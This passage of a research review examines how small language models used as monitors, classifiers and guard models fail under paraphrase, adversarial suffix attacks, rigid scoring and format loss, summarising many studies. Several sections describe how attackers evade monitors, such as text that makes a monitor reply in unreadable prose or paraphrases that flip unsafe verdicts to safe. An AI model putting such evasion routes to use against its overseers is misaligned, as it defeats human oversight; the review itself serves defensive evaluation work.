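The average is within about 6 points of the original in every row, while the best and the worst are 32 to 54 points apart. This gap is not comparable with the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found for prompt formats, because they scored each format on a whole task, whereas Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request. A user would get the score in the "worst" column only by using the model's weakest wording for every request.

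Rewording a single request could still make a model fail, including on the kind of judgment that a monitor makes. When asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, Llama 2 7B said that it probably was, and scored 0.99. When asked the same question in different words, it said that the email did not appear to be spam, and scored 0.0005.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, later found similar gaps in Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They fine-tuned both models to follow instructions and tested them on the same requests and paraphrases, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama averaged 15.4% over the wordings and 15.1% on the originals, so rewording didn't lower its average, but its worst score was 1.4% and its best 47.2%. Mistral's worst was close to zero and its best 43.6%. Because the paraphrases were the same, these results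 don't independently check their quality, but they do show that the gap isn't limited to the older models or to one judge.

Neither study offers an easy way to avoid the bad wordings. Cao and colleagues found that almost no wording was the worst for every model. A prompt's perplexity didn't predict its score, and the Llama 2 models did little better than chance when asked which of two wordings would give the better response. Fu and Barez found that Llama 2 13B's score tended to fall more when a request's worst paraphrase was further from the original in the model's internal activity, though the correlation was weak (0.36). Based on this, they trained models on artificially disturbed activity. The worst scores rose by 0.6 points for Llama and 1.6 for Mistral, and gaps of at least 40 points remained.

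Cao and colleagues had more success combining the wordings. At each step of the response, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities across all eleven wordings. Every wording then leads to the same response, so the best and worst scores are equal by construction. Llama 2 7B scored 22.4% with this method, somewhat above its usual average, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored 17.3%, well below its own. The method also multiplies the computation, which removes much of the reason for using a small model.

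### Why the worst case depends on the number of wordings

Adding wordings to a test can lower the worst score but never raise it. Cao and colleagues show how fast it falls by computing Llama 2 70B's scores for every possible subset of the eleven wordings.

| Wordings per request | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0 points |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 16.3 points |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 33.6 points |
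| 10 | 9.9% | 54.1% | 44.2 points |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 points |

The model is the same in every row. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the scores level off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by about half a point. A test with 30 paraphrases would probably have given a lower worst score.

For a classifier, suppose that item i gets the right label under a fraction qᵢ of all possible wordings. If a test draws k wordings of each of n items independently, the expected worst-case accuracy is

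W(k) = (1/n) Σ qᵢᵏ.

Each term shrinks as k grows unless qᵢ is 0 or 1, so two monitors that are both right 95% of the time can differ in worst-case accuracy. If one is always right on 95% of the items and always wrong on the rest, its worst-case accuracy is 95% for any k. If the other is right under 95% of the wordings of every item, its worst-case accuracy is 77% with five wordings, 60% with ten and 21% with 30. Readers can't tell how unstable the second monitor is from a worst-case figure reported without k.

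The share of questions with a single consistent answer can't rise as wordings are added, whatever the quality of the paraphrases, so only the size of the fall is informative. Lunardi and colleagues overlook this when they interpret their results. They found that the share fell with each added paraphrase, and took this as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses the models and that the paraphrases were sound.

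The same arithmetic makes the best case look better than it is. Wahle and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B could gain 21.1% and overtake Llama 3 70B if it always received its best instruction. Because that instruction is the best of 27 versions, some of the gain would probably disappear on fresh data.

A fair report gives both the average and the worst case, states k (the number of wordings tried per item), and uses the same k for every model it compares. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) includes k in the names of its measures, ER@1 and WER@5, and counts an error only if another model has judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original. The report should also specify whether the worst wording can differ between items. If the model's or judge's output varies between runs, it helps to run one wording k times as well, because the lowest of k noisy scores will be low even when the wording stays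 the same.

On average, small models that can do the task typically lose up to about 10 points when it is paraphrased, and some of that loss may come from faulty paraphrases. "Collapse under paraphrase" is therefore too strong for the average case. It fits the worst case better, at least for open-ended requests, where the scores of small models fell below 10% with only eleven wordings. Those scores compare the quality of responses, so they can't be converted into a monitor's recall. Measuring recall requires paraphrasing the text that the monitor judges.

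## Attacked classifiers and the effect of model size

In the tests so far, researchers wrote the paraphrases before seeing how the tested model would answer. An attacker instead looks for changes that make a model fail, and on ordinary classification tasks such changes can lower a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. Experiments on these tasks also cover a wide range of model sizes, so they can help show whether larger models are harder to fool.

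### Training on a few examples

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared ways of fine-tuning ALBERT, a 235-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in a text. They trained one version of the model on all the training data and the others on 64 labelled examples per class. The six tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

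The simplest few-example method trains the model to choose a label directly. A second method adds a prompt such as "It was ___" to a review, along with solved examples, and trains the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". A third trains separate models on four different prompts and combines their predictions. A fourth does the same, but also has the models label 500 unlabelled texts and trains new models on those texts.

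The attacked items came from Adversarial GLUE, a collection built with 14 attack methods, some automated and some using examples written by people. Human checkers had removed items whose correct answer had changed, which matters because up to 90% of the items some automated methods produce are invalid. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. Random guessing would get about 44%, so the last column shows how much of each model's margin over guessing the attacks removed.

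| Training | Original | Attacked | Drop | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 32.4 points | 69% |
| Few examples, no prompt | 66.2% | 50.9% | 15.3 points | 70% |
| Few examples, one prompt | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.1 points | 81% |
| Few examples, several prompts | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 points | 63% |
| Few examples, several prompts and unlabelled data | 80.8% | 58.1% | 22.7 points | 62% |

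Nookala and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. On that measure, the one-prompt model lost 36.9% and the fully trained model 35.3%, a small difference on which to base a conclusion. The margin over guessing better supports their view that training with one prompt produces a less robust model. It also shows that the model trained without a prompt had a small drop mainly because it had little accuracy to lose.

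Using several prompts and unlabelled data seems to help, but the methods also differed in other ways. The one-prompt model trained for 1,000 steps, while the models for each prompt in the several-prompt method trained for 250. The method with unlabelled data drew two sets of 64 examples per class. None of the models trained on few examples beat the fully trained one on the attacked items.

Using the one-prompt method, Nookala and colleagues then varied the number of examples and the size of the model. Going from 16 to 256 examples per class raised accuracy on attacked film reviews from 56.5% to 63.1%. Going from 12 million to 235 million parameters raised it from 34.2% to 54.1%. Attacked accuracy also rose on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They say that the relative drop in accuracy shrank on both tasks, but in their figures for the second task it grew, from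 29% with 16 examples to 36% with 256, and from 37% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. The smallest model's attacked accuracy on that task was 32.9%, which was already at the level of guessing among its three labels.

These results don't directly apply to few-shot prompts. Researchers call both fine-tuning and prompting with a few examples "few-shot learning", but only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023) points out that prompting therefore rules out the usual defence, which is to train a model on attacked examples until it handles them correctly. An operator can put attacked examples in the prompt, but only as many as fit.

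### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt can make a model more robust, at least when the attack alters the instruction. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instructions in zero-shot prompts and in prompts with three solved examples. Some of their programs searched for typos or synonyms that lowered a model's score on a whole dataset, while others added irrelevant text. The team also tested instructions that imitated the phrasing of people who speak other languages. Five volunteers judged at least 85% of a sample of the altered instructions acceptable.

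Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the original score lost under attack. It averaged 33% to 34% for prompts without examples and 21% for prompts with them, so a score of 80% would fall to about 53% without examples and 63% with them. Prompts with examples lost less on all 13 datasets when the instruction gave the model a role, such as "sentiment classifier", and on 12 of the 13 when it only described the task.

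A likely explanation is that the examples still show the labels and the kind of text even when the instruction is damaged. This would fit Min and colleagues' findings about the information models take from examples.

The benefit is less certain for small models. Only one of the six models in the averages, the 0.8-billion-parameter Flan-T5-large, was small. The averages also include models that did badly before any attack. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna got only 21% of the film reviews right with clean prompts, although there were just two labels, and it had the largest relative loss of the six.

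The PromptRobust attacks also left the examples in the prompt unchanged. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) studies attacks that alter them. Someone trying to get past a monitor usually controls only the message, so PromptRobust is more informative about how carefully an operator has to word the instruction than about whether a user can get a harmful message through.

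Relative loss did not follow model size. It was 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.51 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but these models also differ in their training. Zhu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 with the same fine-tuning. The larger ones were usually more robust, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Size without a defence

Pythia is better suited to this question because its ten models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a project at the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples of a task. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

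The classifiers were accurate on four of the six tasks before any attack. On spam detection, the smallest Pythia model got 98% right and the largest 99%. On film reviews, the figures were 86.1% and 95.5%. Two artificial tasks, comparing passwords and comparing the lengths of words, were also fairly easy. The other two tasks, choosing the more helpful of two replies and choosing the less harmful, were much harder, and no model reached 75%.

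The attacks automatically searched for a short piece of added text that would make the classifier choose the wrong label. The original message stayed in place, so a spam email was still spam. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had labeled the original message correctly, which keeps a model's ordinary mistakes out of the success rate.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size, and size didn't seem to matter for comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

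Part of the irregularity is chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's earlier account of the project, reports that changing the random seed or starting fine-tuning from a slightly earlier version of the same model could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger. The researchers suggest that training can arrive at many solutions that perform about equally well on clean data but differ on attacked data. If so, an operator can't use clean accuracy to choose the more robust of two classifiers, and a comparison of one small model with one large one may mostly reflect chance.

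Newer models show similar irregularities. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter models that score the quality of responses, and found the 3-billion-parameter model generally the most robust. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family on attacked exam questions. But the models had nearly the same accuracy before the attack, so the questions may not have been a good test of the benefit of size.

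Howe and colleagues did find a steady benefit from size on one task, in which Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training, which the researchers think explains the difference.

### Size after adversarial training

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on its own failures. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked part of the training data, added 200 attacked examples with their correct labels to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. They then repeated the process with the updated classifier.

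On several tasks, five rounds of the defence cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so the benefit of size was clearer than without the defence. However, they needed more computation overall because each round is more computationally demanding with a larger model.

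In the earlier account, small models seemed to level off after 30 rounds and remain less robust than large ones, though the researchers warned that longer training might change this. In the later experiments, they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attack's success rate eventually fell below 5% for every size. Extra training can therefore make up for much of a small model's disadvantage against attacks that the training covered.

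Unfamiliar attacks are harder to defend against. When the added text appeared in a slightly different position than in training, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the position changed more, no model was reliably protected.

The evidence is less consistent when models are trained against a weak attack and tested against a much stronger one. In the earlier account, only the larger models gained protection from this training. In the later version, small models gained more, with the attack success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%. That rate is still high, so training against a weak attack did not adequately defend small models in either version.

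### What an attack costs

An attack's success rate depends on how much computation the attacker spends. Howe and colleagues describe the relation approximately as

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. Each doubling of κ multiplies the odds of success, ρ / (1 − ρ), by 2ᵃ. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Doubling the computation would raise the success rate to about 4%, and doubling it six times would raise it to about 57%. A classifier that looks safe in a small test may therefore not be safe against a patient attacker.

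Larger models take more computation to attack. The search needed more steps against larger Pythia models. It needed a similar number of steps against every size of Qwen2.5, but each step took more computation as size increased because the attacker had to run a larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that attacks on larger Qwen2.5 models took more computation but succeeded about as often. A larger model also costs the operator more to run.

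Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. For every size of Pythia on the spam task, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed, so the attacker gains when both double their computation. If the amount the attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's computation, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to make the attacker use twice as much.

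The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continued beyond the model sizes they tested, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They compare how quickly each side's compute requirements grow, not the total each side uses, since a defender trains the model once and an attacker needs compute for each message.

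### Is brittleness specific to small models?

Large models are also sensitive to rewording and reformatting that was not chosen to make them fail. The performance of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 varied widely across prompt formats, and in the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, large models often lost about as many points as small ones. However, some larger models kept more of their margin over guessing. Switching to a larger model may give somewhat steadier answers, but the gain depends on the model family and the task.

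Deliberate attacks work on large models too. Without adversarial training, size helps on some tasks and not on others, so an operator choosing between a 1-billion-parameter monitor and a 10-billion-parameter one would have to attack both to find out which is harder to fool. With adversarial training, size helps more reliably, because a larger model needs fewer attacked examples to learn from and copes better with moderately unfamiliar attacks. This evidence comes mainly from classifiers fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. A monitor that relies on a few-shot prompt has had no such training, so it may not benefit in the same way from a larger model.

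## Wrong answers or wrong format: what the scorer sees

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on the program that scores its answers. If a reworded prompt leads a model to write "The reviewer loved it" instead of POS, a program that looks for POS will mark the answer wrong, even though the model understood the review. Some of the brittleness in the earlier experiments may therefore come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues found a hint of this when a different scoring method reversed the ranking of two prompt formats.

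*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that rigid scoring, rather than any weakness in the models, causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Its evidence is good for average scores but much weaker for individual answers.

### Three ways to score an answer

In log-likelihood scoring, the program gives the model a question with its options, measures how probable each option is as the next piece of text, and records the most probable one as the model's choice. This always produces a valid option, but the result can be misleading if the model would have written something else first. For example, one of Hua and colleagues' prompts asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will put nearly all its probability on "I". Suppose it gives "I" 98%, "A" 0.3% and "C" 0.1%. The program records A, although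 the model might have gone on to write "I have chosen option C". "A" may be ahead of "C" only because many English sentences start with it.

In answer matching, the model writes a reply and a program compares it with the gold answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual program counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the gold answer is "50 years". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) ignores capitals and punctuation because an exact comparison would reject "TechCorp Inc" when the gold answer ends in a full stop. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), two runs of a Qwen model on mathematics problems scored close to zero although the model solved many of the problems. Its output had an extra backslash in the command that marks the final answer, and the program didn't recognise it.

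The third method uses another language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, the gold answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the two answers match. Hua and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and told it to look only at the final answer. A judge can accept "Fifty years", but it requires running a second model on every answer and can make mistakes.

### The scores under a judge

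Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three commercial ones. They used six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with free-form answers, and put each question into 12 prompt templates. For the multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format.

The two scoring methods differed most for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two sets of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the model's written answers, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was about half a point. Gemma 2 evidently could answer most of the questions correctly under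 every template.

The pattern also holds for older models. Llama 2 7B averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 14 points under the rigid methods, and 56% with a standard deviation of 2 points under the judge. Sclar and colleagues used Llama 2 models for much of their work on prompt formats, and neither of their scoring methods would have credited a right answer in an unexpected form. Some of the very large spreads they found are probably due in part to this scoring.

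A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring program simplifies each expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the gold answer, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rules that accept too few forms of a right answer, and a better rule can sometimes fix it.

Scoring with the judge also made the model rankings more consistent, though the improvement was smaller than it appears in the main comparison. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The paper's higher figure for the judge on GPQA Diamond, 0.90, also includes the three commercial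 models, which were not scored by log-likelihood, and adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

For each benchmark, three students checked the judge by hand-marking one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their marks agreed closely with the judge's, so leniency by the judge can't explain the stable averages. The students' marks also show how often changing the template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

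| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 52% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as confirming that templates have little effect on whether an answer is correct. But by the same figures, the result changed at least once for 27% of the questions, and for nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond. Decoding was deterministic, so the changes came from the prompts. A question counts as consistent even if the model got it wrong every time.

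Some of the changes have other explanations. The MATH templates also used different solved examples, and the students agreed with each other less often on NarrativeQA. Neither problem affects Gemma 2's three benchmarks, where 41 of the 150 questions changed.

On ARC-Challenge, results changed for 14% of the sampled questions, while average accuracy hardly moved. If each of those questions went wrong under only one of the 12 templates, they would lower average accuracy by 1.2 points. Someone comparing models on a benchmark can reasonably ignore that, but it matters to an operator who relies on a verdict about one particular message.

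### Verdicts that change without any format error

A stricter test would use a task with two possible labels and count only replies that give one of them. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran such a test in *JudgeSense*, partly in response to Hua and colleagues. They had 25 models act as judges and reworded the instructions. In one task, the models had to say whether a statement was true, answering only YES or NO. One wording asked whether the statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often the verdict varied by chance.

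Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on 99.8% of the 250 statements when the instruction stayed the same, but on only 88.4% when it changed. It never produced a malformed answer on this task, so none of the difference came from format failures. Agreement fell from 91.2% to 85.2% for Qwen3 8B and from 100% to 95.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, though Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size didn't predict stability within a single model family. On a task that involved rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B's agreement fell from 100% to 66.8%.

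No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions ask for exactly the same judgment, and a few statements might be "accurate" without being "factually correct". Still, the results are good evidence that rewording can change a small model's decision as well as the form of its reply.

The instability of small models' true-or-false verdicts does less damage to the argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* than it might seem, because Hua and colleagues' judge had the gold answer and only had to compare two answers. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. A monitor has no gold answer, so its task is closer to deciding whether a statement is true, where small models' verdicts did change.

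### Small models that lose the format

A right answer in the wrong form, which Hua and colleagues treat as a scoring problem, may also mean that the model failed to follow an instruction about the form. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five compact models. Some requests called for a bare label or a single choice, but the variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose, even with deterministic decoding. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word. Task type predicted the failure better than model choice did.

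Liu and Meng say that the other 78% or so fell outside the permitted answers entirely. That share probably includes some replies that named a wrong label, since the two shares add up to 100% and leave no separate category for them. A rewrite that expands a request may also weaken its instruction to give only a label, in which case prose is a reasonable reply.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) separate the two kinds of failure more clearly in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They asked eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories, using an original prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements. Each reply had to be in JSON with three fields: the label, a supporting phrase copied from the article, and three telling words or phrases. The table gives the share of replies from which a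 program could extract valid JSON and the share of labels that matched those from the original prompt. For the second measure, the researchers also looked for labels in malformed replies.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
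| Mistral, 7 billion | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |

Qwen2.5 usually chose the same category whichever prompt it received, but two of the paraphrases made more than two-thirds of its replies invalid JSON. For example, it correctly labelled an article about golf's Ryder Cup as Sports under both the original prompt and a paraphrase, but under the paraphrase it left out the square brackets around the list of telling phrases, which made the whole reply invalid. Random variation between runs can't explain this many failures, because for 98.4% of the articles the model produced valid JSON in all three runs of the original prompt.

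Mistral and four other models kept the format under almost every wording, so losing it isn't a general property of small models. The three-field reply was also harder to produce than a bare label, and the 150-token limit may have cut some replies short. But the prompts required JSON with no other text, and no model produced that in more than about 15% of its replies to any prompt. A program that accepted only clean JSON would have rejected most replies, even from the stable models.

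Long and misleading conversations can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, both compressed to run on a laptop, as advisers speaking as a fictional character. In one task, a user who has slept badly plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors. The model had to return both a spoken reply and an assessment in a fixed JSON structure. The researchers then added material to the prompt in stages, starting with a conversation in which the assistant had already tolerated "one energy drink".

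The table gives the share of runs with no usable structure. It also gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the right advice appeared anywhere in the reply, whatever its format. Each condition had 20 runs.

| Material in the prompt | Llama: no structure | Llama: advice | Gemma: no structure | Gemma: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 0% | 0.78 | 5% | 0.73 |
| 8 to 10 misleading turns | 25% | 0.71 | 85% | 0.69 |
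| Also a long, anxious message | 80% | 0.33 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Also examples of the character's speech | 95% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.47 |

The first stage mainly damaged the format. Gemma's output lost its structure in 17 of 20 runs, but its advice barely changed. When more material was added, the advice got worse too, so a lenient reader would have restored only part of the credit that the scoring program withheld.

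The 20 runs cover only two tasks, repeated with two characters and five random seeds, so the percentages could be very different on other tasks. The models also had additional training on only 20 examples. When Nakatsu and Wang used a separate prompt for the assessment and included only the current request, both models always produced the structure. This suggests that a monitor should see only as much of a conversation as it needs, although it might then miss harm that becomes clear only over several messages.

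### What an unreadable reply costs a monitor

A program that expects a fixed label can't use a misformatted answer, even if a judge model would accept it. Suppose a monitor is meant to output "safe" or "unsafe" but instead writes "This message seems to be asking how to get into someone else's account, which is concerning". A researcher using a judge model would count the reply as correct, but the program has no verdict to act on, so the operator needs to decide beforehand what the program does in such cases.

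How the program treats unreadable replies affects both recall and false alarms. Suppose that 10% of a monitor's replies are unreadable, for harmful and harmless messages alike, and that it flags 90% of the harmful messages when its reply is readable. If the program treats unreadable replies as "safe", recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If it treats them as "unsafe", recall is 91%, but the program also flags 10% of all harmless messages. In a stream of 100,000 messages with 100 harmful ones, that adds 9,990 false alarms. Rerunning the monitor takes more computation and doesn't help if decoding is deterministic.

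Under two of the paraphrases, only 31% of Qwen2.5's replies were readable. If a monitor had the same readable share and its program treated unreadable replies as "safe", its recall could not exceed 31%, however good its judgment. Testing the instruction beforehand would reveal this failure, but not one that depends on the user's message. A user who found text that reliably made the monitor reply in prose could get past it without changing its judgment.

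### What constrained output repairs

Constrained decoding prevents most format failures. At each step, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the required format, and the model continues with one of the rest. A monitor limited to "safe" and "unsafe", for example, can't write prose. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that the worrying case is then a wrong answer in a valid format. It suggests that this matters most for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write out intermediate steps that a rigid format doesn't allow.

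*The Format Tax* (2026) measured both effects on reasoning problems, using four output formats and six models. On average, the share of outputs in a valid format rose from 56% to 92%, while the share of correct answers fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The second measure includes correct answers in an invalid format. The table shows three small models.

| Model | Valid: free | Valid: constrained | Correct: free | Correct: constrained |
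|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.6% | 95.6% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 39.3% | 91.2% | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 36.1% | 86.1% | 39.5% | 38.1% |

The constraint didn't lead Olmo 3 to produce more correct answers, but it made more of them usable by a program. Without it, at most 39.3% of replies were both valid and correct, because only 39.3% were valid. With it, at least 52.2% were both, because 61.0% were correct and only 8.8% were invalid.

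Constraining the output may not change the score when the answer is a simple label. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) asked Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters to classify film reviews by returning exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 81.6% with and without the constraint. The prompt alone was enough to get the right format, so the other 18.4% of answers were wrong labels.

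Constrained decoding can also turn the scoring problem in *Flaw or Artifact?* into a real performance failure. When each permitted label is a single token and the program takes the most probable one, constrained decoding is the same calculation as log-likelihood scoring. If the prompt invites the model to begin with "I have chosen", the program discards that opening and picks between labels to which the model gave almost no probability. Gemma 2's 25% on ARC-Challenge was a misleading measure of its science knowledge, but a monitor whose verdicts were read in the same way, with the same mismatch between prompt and labels, would really perform that badly. The prompt therefore has to ask for the label as the next word, and the operator has to test the prompt and the constraint together.

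Speed is a smaller concern. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, methods with constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as the plain prompt on one set of arithmetic problems, though they were no slower on a second set. Those replies contained whole solutions, whereas a one-word verdict needs constrained decoding for only a token or two.

Constraining a monitor's output also makes its failures harder to detect. An operator can count unreadable replies without any gold answers, and a sudden rise warns that something has changed, but wrong labels in a valid format don't add to that count. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL lost half its accuracy at labeling images as the number of solved examples in its prompt grew. Every reply was still a valid label, so only a comparison with gold answers could have revealed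 the loss.

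## Safety classifiers that change their verdict on a paraphrase

A guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the first reply counts as safe and the second as unsafe, although both are harmless refusals. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) use this example in *Guarding the Meaning* to introduce their tests of six guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They read each verdict from a probability, so a verdict can't change just because the model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

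### Flip rates for six guard models

A guard model often receives the user's prompt along with the response, but its instructions tell it to judge only the response. Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech, and used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 to write responses. They then instructed the same model to rephrase each response without changing its meaning or tone, and used it to check whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. They excluded paraphrases that failed this check from the test.

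The researchers sorted the original responses into three bins by the guard's score. Responses with a score of 0.25 or less were confidently unsafe, those with 0.75 or more were confidently safe, and the rest were ambiguous. The table gives the label flip rate in each bin.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
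| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

Near-ties can explain many of the flips in the ambiguous bin. Confidently unsafe responses score 0.25 or less and flip only if the score rises to at least 0.5, yet between 36% and 75% of them had a paraphrase that scored that high.

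For a monitor, a change from unsafe to safe matters most, because a harmful response would then reach the user unflagged. All flips in the confidently unsafe bin go in that direction. Flips in the confidently safe bin are usually false alarms, and even a low flip rate can produce many of them when nearly all traffic is harmless.

However, the bins depend on the guards' own scores, not human labels. Some responses in the unsafe bin may have been harmless, in which case a flip to safe would correct a mistake. The rates measure instability, so they can't be converted into lost recall.

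### How far to trust the rates

Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses fell into each bin, even in their appendix, but the percentages suggest that the unsafe bins were small. A rate of 35.71% matches 5 flips in 14 responses, and 53.12% matches 17 in 32, though the true counts could be multiples of these. If Granite Guardian 2B flipped on 5 of 14, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 16% to 61%. The smaller Llama Guard flipped more often than the larger one, while the smaller Granite Guardian flipped less often than its larger version, but with so few responses both differences could be due to chance.

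The label flip rate also depends on the number of paraphrases per response, which the paper doesn't state. If each response had ten paraphrases, and each paraphrase had an independent 7% chance of flipping the label, about half of the responses would count as flipped.

The filter is another weak point, because Qwen, a 4-billion-parameter model, checked its own paraphrases. The paper's main text reports that Qwen reached over 90% precision on very similar sentences. In the appendix's test on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted were similar enough to meet the researchers' working standard. Also requiring Qwen to be at least 98% confident raised precision to 92%, but it then found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The researchers describe such a confidence requirement as optional.

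The 64% figure probably understates how well the filter worked on the actual paraphrases. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most of the paraphrases should be, because the model that wrote them was told to keep the meaning. But even if only 4% of the paraphrases were faulty, about a third of all sets of ten would contain at least one.

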